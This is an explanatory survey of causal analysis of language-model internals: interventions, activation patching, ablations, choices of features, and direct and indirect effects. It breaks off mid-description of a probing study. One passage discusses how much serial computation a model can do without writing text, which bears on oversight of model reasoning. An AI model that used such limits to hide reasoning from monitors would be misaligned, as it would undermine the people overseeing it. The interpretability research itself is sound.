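# Causal structure among the internal representations of language models and its role in generating text

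## What can cause what inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. In doing so, it produces thousands of intermediate lists of numbers, called vectors. A latent is one of these vectors or a part of one. Causal analysis of internal representations studies which latents affect which others, and how those effects reach the text the model writes. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computation, and most of its vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference.

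Causal questions about language models are difficult for different reasons than those in epidemiology. An epidemiologist who wants to know whether a drug causes a side effect has no equations for the human body and can run only a few experiments, while someone studying a language model has every equation and can rerun any experiment as often as the computing budget allows. Understanding the difficulties with language models requires knowing roughly how the network computes.

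### From text to the next token

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026). The network looks up a starting vector for the token at each position in the text and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. This running vector at each position is called the residual stream.

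Nearly all language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network (often "MLP") then transforms the vector at each position separately. Write h(l, t) for the latent after layer l at position t, with h(0, t) for the starting vector. The equations that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of the field then come to this, once one leaves out a rescaling step as they do:

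m(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + Attention of h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t)

h(l, t) = m(l, t) + MLP of m(l, t)

Attention runs in several parallel units called heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It scores the query at position t against the keys, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. It then multiplies this sum by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at t. Generating text from left to right requires a restriction called the causal mask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula in which the mask adds minus infinity to the score of every position after t, so that those positions get a weight of exactly zero.

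After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass. The process repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end.

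### The rule for possible arrows

A structural causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, an equation that computes its value from other variables, its parents. Drawing an arrow from every parent gives a graph. A neural network already has this form. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) sets it out for a small network, the input is the only variable whose value comes from outside, and no randomness enters anywhere further in. (Chance enters a language model only when the program draws a token.)

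An intervention replaces one of the equations. The notation do(h := v) means the researcher sets the latent h to the value v during a run and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. This differs from waiting for an input on which h happens to equal v, because whatever produced v on such an input is also present and may affect the output by other routes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a toy circuit with four binary inputs. One gate checks whether the first two inputs agree, another checks whether the last two agree, and a final gate checks whether the results of those two checks agree. If a researcher holds the second gate at "yes", the last two inputs no longer affect the output, because the intervention cuts their only path to it.

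The two equations above determine which arrows a transformer can contain. The only latents on the right-hand side for h(l, t) are those of layer l−1 at positions up to t. Substituting the equations into one another, layer by layer, shows that within one forward pass, h(k, s) can affect h(l, t) only if k is smaller than l and s is no later than t.

In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", with each word as one token, the latent after layer 5 at "Tower" can affect the latents after layer 6 at "Tower", "is" and "in". It cannot affect the layer-5 latent at "in" or anything at "Eiffel". Two latents of the same layer never affect each other within a forward pass. If their values move together across many prompts, the cause is in earlier layers or in the text. Likewise, of the latents after the last layer, only those at the final position affect the next token.

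A later token cannot change the keys and values of an earlier one, so programs that run language models store them once and reuse them for every new token. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) expresses the same fact as a triangular matrix of derivatives of latents with respect to input positions.

When the nodes of the graph are smaller than whole residual vectors, one node can affect another in the same layer. For example, an attention head can affect a neuron in its own layer, because attention comes before the feed-forward network. If the nodes are whole residual vectors, layer 3 affects layer 7 only through layers 4, 5 and 6. But layer 3 has arrows straight to layer 7 if the nodes are heads and feed-forward blocks, because the residual stream is a sum and each component's output stays in it as a term. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026)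 uses this second kind of graph, as does most work on the subject. The model's computation is the same in both graphs, so whether an effect counts as "direct" depends partly on the choice of nodes.

Generation adds one more path. The layer-5 latent at position t can affect the logits through the remaining layers, and so influence which token is chosen. That token becomes the input at position t+1, where it can affect the layer-5 latent. In GPT-2, this path carries only the choice of one token out of 50,257, while each residual vector in the smallest version has 768 numbers. The layer-5 latent at t can also affect latents in higher layers at t+1 through attention, without passing through the text.

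Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, also describe paths that avoid the text as going only "up" to later layers or "right" to later positions, so information can return from later layers to earlier ones only through a sampled token. This limits how many sequential steps a model can compute without writing anything down. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 elementary operations for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest.

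Some designs break the rule. A recurrent layer passes a state from each position to the next, so latents in the same layer affect one another. In latent-reasoning models such as COCONUT, the last-layer latent becomes the next input, with no token sampled in between. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore models each reasoning step as a function of all the steps before it. Judging by public information, few of the strongest current models seem to use these designs. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Long loops through latents would make the graph far deeper than that.

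### Three meanings of "causal structure"

The arrows so far are links in the computation, and in a sense they are all known before anyone runs an experiment. That knowledge is of limited help because the rule, though it excludes many arrows, still leaves an enormous number. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) counts 630 million pairs in the smallest GPT-2 in which one component's output could enter another's input, and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Wang also computed from the weights how well each pair's output and input directions line up, which took 11 minutes for the larger model on a single consumer graphics card. Such a map is therefore quick to compute, but it shows only the channels that the weights permit, and a given prompt may use very few of them.

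Even a list of the channels in use would describe only multiplications and additions, without showing that the network is, for example, comparing two dates. Geiger and colleagues recall an old thought experiment from cognitive science about what would remain to be explained if we could record and alter every neuron in a brain at will. Many philosophers and psychologists have answered "nearly everything", because a good explanation of thought describes a computation at a higher level than neurons. Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers on language models often have this kind of access.

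The other common meaning of "causal structure" is that higher level, a simpler algorithm that the network carries out. The three-gate toy circuit has seven variables, and Geiger and colleagues give a small neural network with thirteen variables that implements it. One pair of units in the network's first hidden layer corresponds to the gate for the first two inputs. That gate outputs "yes" exactly when the two units have equal values. Another pair corresponds in the same way to the gate for the last two inputs, and the four units of the second hidden layer correspond to nothing in the circuit. Someone who knows the circuit can predict what happens when an experimenter gives one of those pairs the values it takes on a different input. This relation between a detailed model and a simpler one is called causal abstraction.

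People also use "causal structure" for relations among the things that text describes, such as drought causing a failed harvest. Pietsch uses it this way in arguing that language models learn causal structure from text by a logic akin to the experimental method. On this account, training on huge numbers of varied contexts shows which words make a difference to what follows and which don't. Whether or not this account is right, it concerns relations in the world or in the text.

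The causal relations that a text describes need not match those inside the network, and can run the other way. In the sentence "The harvest failed because of the drought", the effect comes before the cause. Within a forward pass, latents at "harvest" can affect latents at the later word "drought", but not the reverse. An algorithm that fits a graph to recordings of a model's features may well find a link between drought and harvest. The link could reflect how often the two topics occur together in writing, a step in the network's computation, or both, and researchers can't tell which from the recordings alone.

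### What observing, intervening and asking "what if" can support

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association is about what goes together in observed data, intervention is about what happens when someone changes a variable, and counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself justify a claim at the next. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. Let y stand for whether the model refuses and h for a latent at some layer.

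An associational study records h on many prompts and checks whether it predicts refusal, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a latent. A successful probe is evidence that refusal can be decoded from this layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal or that any later part of the network uses the information.

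To test a claim at the level of intervention, the experimenter sets the latent h to a value v and compares the resulting refusal rate, p(y | do(h := v)), with the ordinary rate. If the rates differ, intervening on h changes refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues caution that this does not make h *the* refusal mechanism, since other paths might also produce refusals, and that it does not guarantee anything about new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

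The counterfactual question is about a single case, such as what change to h would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt that it complied with. The answer holds for that forward pass, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

It is debatable how far apart the last two levels, intervention and counterfactual, are inside a network. Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual is to infer the outside factors from what happened, change the variable, and recompute with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have produced had layer 5 held the values it takes for "The Colosseum is in". They say that activation patching, which replaces a latent with its value from a run on another input, makes the change but lacks the structural model needed for the rest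 of the recipe. But that model is available for a single forward pass, because the equations are known and the only outside factor is the prompt, which the researcher has. Rerunning the same prompt with the Colosseum values in layer 5 therefore gives the counterfactual probabilities for the next token.

Interventions and counterfactuals do differ in two other situations. The first is when the program samples tokens at random, because the outside factors then include the random draws. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two causal models can give the same results for every intervention but different answers about what a given text would have been. The second is when the question is about a concept, as in "Would the model have refused if the request had looked more dangerous?" This question doesn't specify a vector,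 so somebody has to decide which change to which latent counts as looking more dangerous before the answer can be computed. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching in transformers amounts to a true counterfactual as an open problem.

Their criticism of the wording holds either way. They classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supported. That proportion is approximate because a language model did the first round of classification and the papers were not a systematic sample.

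### When the evidence leaves more than one answer

A question asked at the right level may still not have a unique answer. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it, or one set of equivalent values. Suppose a probe predicts refusal from h almost perfectly. This could be because h causes refusal, or because an earlier layer encodes something else, such as the presence of violent words, that affects both h and refusal by separate routes. The effect of h on refusal is not identifiable from the recordings, because they fit both explanations, but a single intervention on h can distinguish between them.

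When a network's equations are known, researchers can find the effect of any fully specified intervention by running it, but they still have to choose the variables. Geiger and colleagues show this with a second version of the toy circuit. It keeps the gate that checks whether the first two inputs agree, but another gate now computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. The two versions give the same output on every input, and anyone who knows the values in one can work out the values in the other. The first gate's value is a cause of the output in the original, but changing it alone in the second version leaves the output the same. An experiment can decide between the two descriptions only after someone has specified which variables it may set separately. In a residual vector of 768 numbers, any direction is as easy to set as any other, so the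 equations don't determine which variables to choose.

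## Choosing the units: neurons, directions or learned features

The coarsest candidates for the nodes of a causal graph are whole residual vectors, one per layer and position. Researchers can read them directly from the model without training or approximating anything, and there are few of them. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 120, plus the starting vectors. But each vector holds everything the model has stored at that point in the text. If a researcher replaces the layer-5 vector at "Tower" and the answer changes, the cause could be information about the landmark, the grammar or the language of the prompt.

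Attention heads are smaller units (the smallest GPT-2 has 144), and their attention weights show which positions they draw on. But nothing restricts a head to one function, and it still adds a vector of many numbers to the residual stream. Getting a node for a single property requires dividing vectors up, which can be done in infinitely many ways.

### How rotating the axes changes the graph

Suppose a latent consists of two numbers, p and q. An earlier layer sets p to 1 if the subject is plural, and q to 1 if the sentence is about the past. A later unit, Y, uses p to make the verb singular or plural, and another unit, Z, uses q to set the verb's tense. The graph has four arrows in two separate chains, subject → p → Y and time → q → Z.

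Now describe the same latent with axes turned by 45 degrees:

u = (p + q)/√2, v = (p − q)/√2

The subject now affects both u and v, and so does the time. Y depends on both u and v, because it depends on p = (u + v)/√2, and so does Z, because it depends on q = (u − v)/√2. The graph now has eight arrows instead of four, and it no longer has separate chains. For a plural subject in the present, p = 1, q = 0, and u and v are both about 0.71. Setting u to zero lowers p from 1 to 0.5 and changes q from 0 to −0.5. An experimenter would correctly report that u affects both number and tense.

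A programmer could build the rotated version by rotating the weights that write to the latent and the weights that read from it. Its output would match the original's on every input.

This stops working wherever the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. One common function replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). In the rotated axes the same point is u = 0 and v = 1.41. Neither is negative, so the function changes nothing and the network computes a different result. Researchers call the axes on which such a function acts a privileged basis. The residual stream has none by design, but every feed-forward layer has one inside it. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers that enter the second multiplication are the neurons. Each neuron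 adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

### Why many researchers gave up on neurons

Neurons therefore have two advantages as nodes. They come with the model, and together they account for a feed-forward layer's output exactly, apart from constant terms. However, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Its best-known example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An arrow from such a neuron to the output still represents a real causal effect, but it has no single interpretation.

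The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. When only a few features are active at a time, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each one a direction nearly perpendicular to the others, with a little interference between them. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, when features are exactly perpendicular to each other but lie at an angle to the neuron axes. A rotation could then align each feature with its own axis, which is impossible under superposition because there are more features than axes.

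### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

Both explanations treat features as directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models represent high-level concepts this way. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three meanings of this hypothesis. The first is that word pairs such as "king"/"queen" and "man"/"woman" all differ along one direction. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third is that adding a vector to a representation changes that concept and no other.

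They then connect the three at the last layer, where the model turns a final latent λ(x) for the context x and an output vector γ(y) for each word y into a probability:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀ γ(y))

A concept, in their sense, is a variable that the context influences and that in turn influences the output word. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English/French and male/female are separable because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English/French and English/Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

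One would like separable concepts to have perpendicular directions, but angles depend on the axes here too. Replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), for any invertible matrix A. The products λ(x)ᵀγ(y) stay the same and so do all the probabilities, but the angles change. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it gives no reason to trust the ordinary angle. Park and colleagues instead *require* separable concepts to be perpendicular and look for a measure of angle, an inner product, that makes them so. They assume that in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are independent. This leads to the causal inner product

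⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩_C = γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z

where γ̄_W and γ̄_Z are the directions of concepts W and Z among the output vectors, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. Even this is one choice from a family, with as many free parameters as the vectors have dimensions.

One study tested 27 concepts in Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of them, the vector differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. Adding the male/female vector to the final latent for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word in place of "king", but barely changed the relative probability of "king" and "King".

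The word "causal" in Park and colleagues' "causal inner product" refers to concepts causing output words, not to latents causing one another. Within a forward pass, a final latent does not affect any other latent. Two concepts with perpendicular directions in the final latent may still have affected each other in any way ten layers earlier. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers.

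Some properties may need more than one dimension. If a model laid out the days of the week on a circle, the natural node would be a plane, and an experimenter would have to set two numbers together. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, treats this as a minor complication. It gives more weight to whether representations are linear, meaning that adding vectors combines features and scaling a vector changes a feature's strength. According to the note, most current work could adapt to multi-dimensional features, but if linearity in this sense failed, it would be "back to the drawing board". Methods that search for a subspace to match a given variable, including non-linear methods, are used to test proposed algorithms.

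### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Finding directions from word pairs requires knowing in advance which concepts to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It takes a latent x with d numbers and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

f = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f has D entries, where D is much larger than d. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Older versions use a different nonlinearity and penalise large activations instead. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b so that x̂ comes close to x over many texts. Each entry of f is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction it adds to x̂.

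Writing a latent as a sum of a few concept directions assumes more than the linear representation hypothesis, because concepts can have directions even if the whole latent is not such a sum. The part the sum misses, x − x̂, must either enter the graph as an uninterpreted node or be left out, and it can matter a good deal. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute.

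A transcoder has nearly the same equations but a different target. It receives the input x of a feed-forward layer and has to produce that layer's output y:

ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

An autoencoder reconstructs a vector the network has already computed, whereas a transcoder approximates the step that computes it. Each transcoder feature therefore reads from one direction and writes to another, which makes transcoders convenient for tracing links from one feature to another.

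Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary model, so Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) built a small one whose units are known. It has five layers, was trained on short children's stories, and uses only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer at a time. They trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, with the same dictionary size and sparsity, and found the learned feature closest to each real neuron. The average cosine similarity between output directions, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The test favors the transcoder, because the layer has almost exactly the same form as a transcoder. Its score was still well below 1, which is a reason for caution about features learned from ordinary models, where nobody can check them this way.

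### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to them. Those had used the layer's output vector, which has no privileged basis, where they should have used the numbers just after the nonlinearity. The authors looked for circuits, small sets of nodes that suffice for a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". For each of four sentence types they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested on 40 others. They kept the top-ranked units, set the rest to their averages, and measured

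faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

where m is the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong verb form. The change of location alone made circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better method of ranking as well, around 200 neurons came close to a faithfulness of 1, about as few units as with autoencoder features.

They also traced how the model's chat version answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with informative descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted the 23 into six groups. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

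These are narrow tasks. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition had been a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of the original evidence for it. Neurons in current models can take positive and negative values, so the essay counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. On this account, much apparent polysemanticity arises when a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones, as with a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

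Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Some experimental evidence also suggests that compressing a network mixes its features. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to reproduce their sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. But that layer had to imitate features chosen for it, and a network that learns directly from text may learn coarser ones, as Cammarata expects.

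A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. To stay within that limit, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the count per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

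The number of neurons matters most for a causal graph. For a ten-token prompt, the graph of the largest Gemma 3 model would have nearly three million neuron nodes. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons because they had to preserve just one grammatical contrast, so the size of a circuit for a single behaviour is a poor guide to the size of the whole graph.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focus on what a neuron contributes rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs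 to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers, which makes arrows that skip layers easier to interpret.

The 1% figure counts unrelated concepts added at the same moment, so it does not show that each neuron has only one use. The figure also depends on the J-lens, a tool that translates a latent into words using averaged derivatives. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some text positions corrupts that average.

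### What learned features add, and whether they are unique

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compare neurons with learned features from transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. The clearest advantage of learned features is on specific, rare things. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they picked the best-matching unit and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with learned features and for almost none with neurons. Learned features also reproduce a layer's output vector more accurately and keep their meaning at weaker activations, while neurons are about as easy to interpret only when they fire strongly.

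That last advantage may matter less than it seems. When Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced layers with only their most active neurons plus one trained linear correction, the model's next-token probabilities stayed closer to the original than when transcoders replaced the layers. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs apparently has little effect on the model's predictions.

They also found that many learned features read and write nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In 13 public transcoders, these features were a minority of the dictionary but typically made up around half or more of all feature activations in late layers. Early layers had few of them.

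The equations above don't guarantee that training finds the same features each time. The authors trained transcoders more than once from different random starting values. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in another run, and roughly three quarters of those corresponded to single neurons. With a million features, only about 22,000 (about 2%) had a match. The unmatched features had also moved less from their random starting values.

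These figures are for transcoders. Sparse autoencoders could differ, but there is little reason to expect them to do better, given how poorly the autoencoder recovered known units in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. Good scores on ordinary quality measures wouldn't show that they do, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well. Proofs of uniqueness exist under further assumptions, which are discussed with the methods for learning concept graphs from recordings.

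Until someone shows that those assumptions hold, a team cannot infer from its own graph alone that its features are separate parts of the model. Two teams can train dictionaries on the same layer of the same model and get largely different nodes for their graphs. Both can intervene correctly and measure real effects, yet an arrow in one graph may have no counterpart in the other.

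## Changing one internal vector and measuring the effect

After choosing a latent, researchers can change it during a run and measure how the output changes. A common experiment uses two prompts that differ in one respect. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" is replaced with "Mary", the right continuation is "John". Researchers call the original the clean prompt and the altered version the corrupted prompt.

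Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) follow the standard procedure for activation patching in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They run the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, and save the latents from the clean run. They then run the corrupted prompt again with one latent set to its saved value. If the output moves back towards the clean answer, the latent carries information the answer depends on.

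For the two names, a convenient measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after patching. Then

recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75

Wong and colleagues use the same formula with the logit of the clean answer alone. With the difference between the two names' logits, a change that raises both equally cancels out. Some researchers measure the probability of the answer instead, but it hardly changes when it is already close to 0 or 1.

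A share of 0.75 means that restoring this latent undoes three quarters of the change in the output. It doesn't mean that three quarters of the computation happens there, and the shares of different latents don't have to add up to 1. The residual vector at the final position after the last layer always has a share of exactly 1, because the next-token logits depend only on that vector. Vectors a few layers earlier may also have shares close to 1.

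The result also depends on how the two prompts differ. Wong and colleagues corrupted multiple-choice questions in two ways. They changed the letter of the correct option to test for latents that carry the letter to output, and changed the option's content to test for latents that carry the chosen answer.

### What to put in the latent's place

Researchers can also replace a latent with other values, or add something to it.

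| Intervention | What the latent becomes | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Whether the output depends on the latent at all, including any constant part |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of texts | Whether the output depends on how the latent varies between texts |
| Resample ablation, or noising | Its value on another input, usually the corrupted prompt | Whether the clean answer needs this latent |
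| Denoising | Its value on the clean prompt, during a corrupted run | Whether this latent is enough to restore the clean answer |
| Steering | Its current value plus a chosen vector | Whether a push in this direction can change the output |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average and the deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the network. If later layers rely on a head's average output, setting the output to zero can disrupt tasks that don't depend on the deviation.

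In many models, zero ablation and mean ablation have similar effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of ablating the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, compared with about 6% when five random heads were ablated. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the effects of the two ablations had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five model families but only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five families were close to zero, which makes the two ablations nearly the same, whereas those in GPT-2 often were not.

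Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair a true statement with a false one that differs only in the attribute it asserts. If a neuron has activation a on the statement under study and a′ on its partner, setting it to v amounts to a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it midway between its values on the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the other statement. If a = 4 and a′ = 1, setting the neuron to an overall average of 2 gives a dose of −0.33, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) gives −1.67, well past its value on the other statement. For a second neuron with activations of 1 and −1, zero ablation gives a dose of exactly 0. Zero ablation therefore more than reverses the signal in the first neuron but only removes it in the second,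 so a larger effect for the first neuron wouldn't show that it matters more.

Steering a model along a direction is useful for controlling it, but a strong push may create an internal state that wouldn't normally occur. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses that direction.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Noising and denoising the same latent can give very different results. If x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one and Y the logit difference, then Y(x, M(x′)) is the logit difference on the clean prompt when latent M has its value from the corrupted one. The total effect of changing the prompt is Y(x) − Y(x′), which is 4 in the example. The part that passes through M is called the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. The residual stream always provides a path around any single head or feed-forward block.

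Suppose that noising M lowers the clean run's logit difference from 3 to 2. Then

denoising effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′) = 2 − (−1) = 3

noising effect = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) = 3 − 2 = 1

direct effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′) = 2 − (−1) = 3

Denoising and noising both measure an effect through M, yet one gives 3 and the other 1. In this example either M or the rest of the model can bring the logit difference up to 2, and having both adds only 1 more. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the gap the interaction effect:

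interaction = noising effect − denoising effect = 1 − 3 = −2

total effect = denoising effect + direct effect + interaction = 3 + 3 − 2 = 4

(The term "natural indirect effect" can mean either quantity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for the noising effect, and Pearl used it for the denoising effect.)

They also prove a formula for the interaction:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in M when the prompt changes, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses M. H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, which describes the curvature of the later computation. If the later layers only scaled and added their inputs, H̄ would be zero, and noising and denoising would give the same result.

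The choice of corrupted prompt matters a good deal because of δ_M and δ_B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 by each effect on sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping the names, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92. When they instead used unrelated names with no repetition, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in the next larger GPT-2 it was 0.15.

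Kevin Wang and colleagues had mapped a circuit of 26 heads for this task in 2023, so the roles of many heads are known. Four of them show how much the scores can differ with unrelated names:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover: writes the right name | +2.58 | +0.29 | −2.28 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction head: helps detect the repeated name | +0.02 | +1.08 | +1.06 |
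| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition head: turns name movers away from the repeated name | −0.02 | +1.21 | +1.24 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover: favours the wrong name | −1.61 | −1.25 | +0.37 |

The name mover in layer 9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest noising effect, because other heads still write the correct name when this head is missing. Denoising almost entirely misses the induction head, whose output is useful only when other heads are also processing a repeated name. Researchers often check their methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, where this problem hardly arises. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was practically zero throughout.

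The same definitions apply when the cause is a latent rather than a prompt. The total effect of latent A on latent B is the change in B when a researcher alters A and lets everything in between recompute. The direct effect is the change in B when the researcher alters A but holds the other latents under study at their original values, as in path patching.

### Why a readable latent may have no effect

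Suppose a model stores whether a sentence's subject is plural in two numbers, p and q, which always match, and the unit that sets the verb form takes only q as input. A probe can predict perfectly from p whether the subject is plural, but changing p alone does not change the verb.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examines how well a variable can be read from a model's internal vectors, how much changing those vectors affects the output, and how the relation between the two develops during training. The study covers six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between training steps 1,000 and 143,000, on four families of tasks. For each combination, Xun trained a probe to read a target variable from the residual stream, then added the probe's direction to the same residual stream vector and measured how much the correct answer's logit changed relative to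 the highest competing logit. As a control, Xun added random vectors of the same length.

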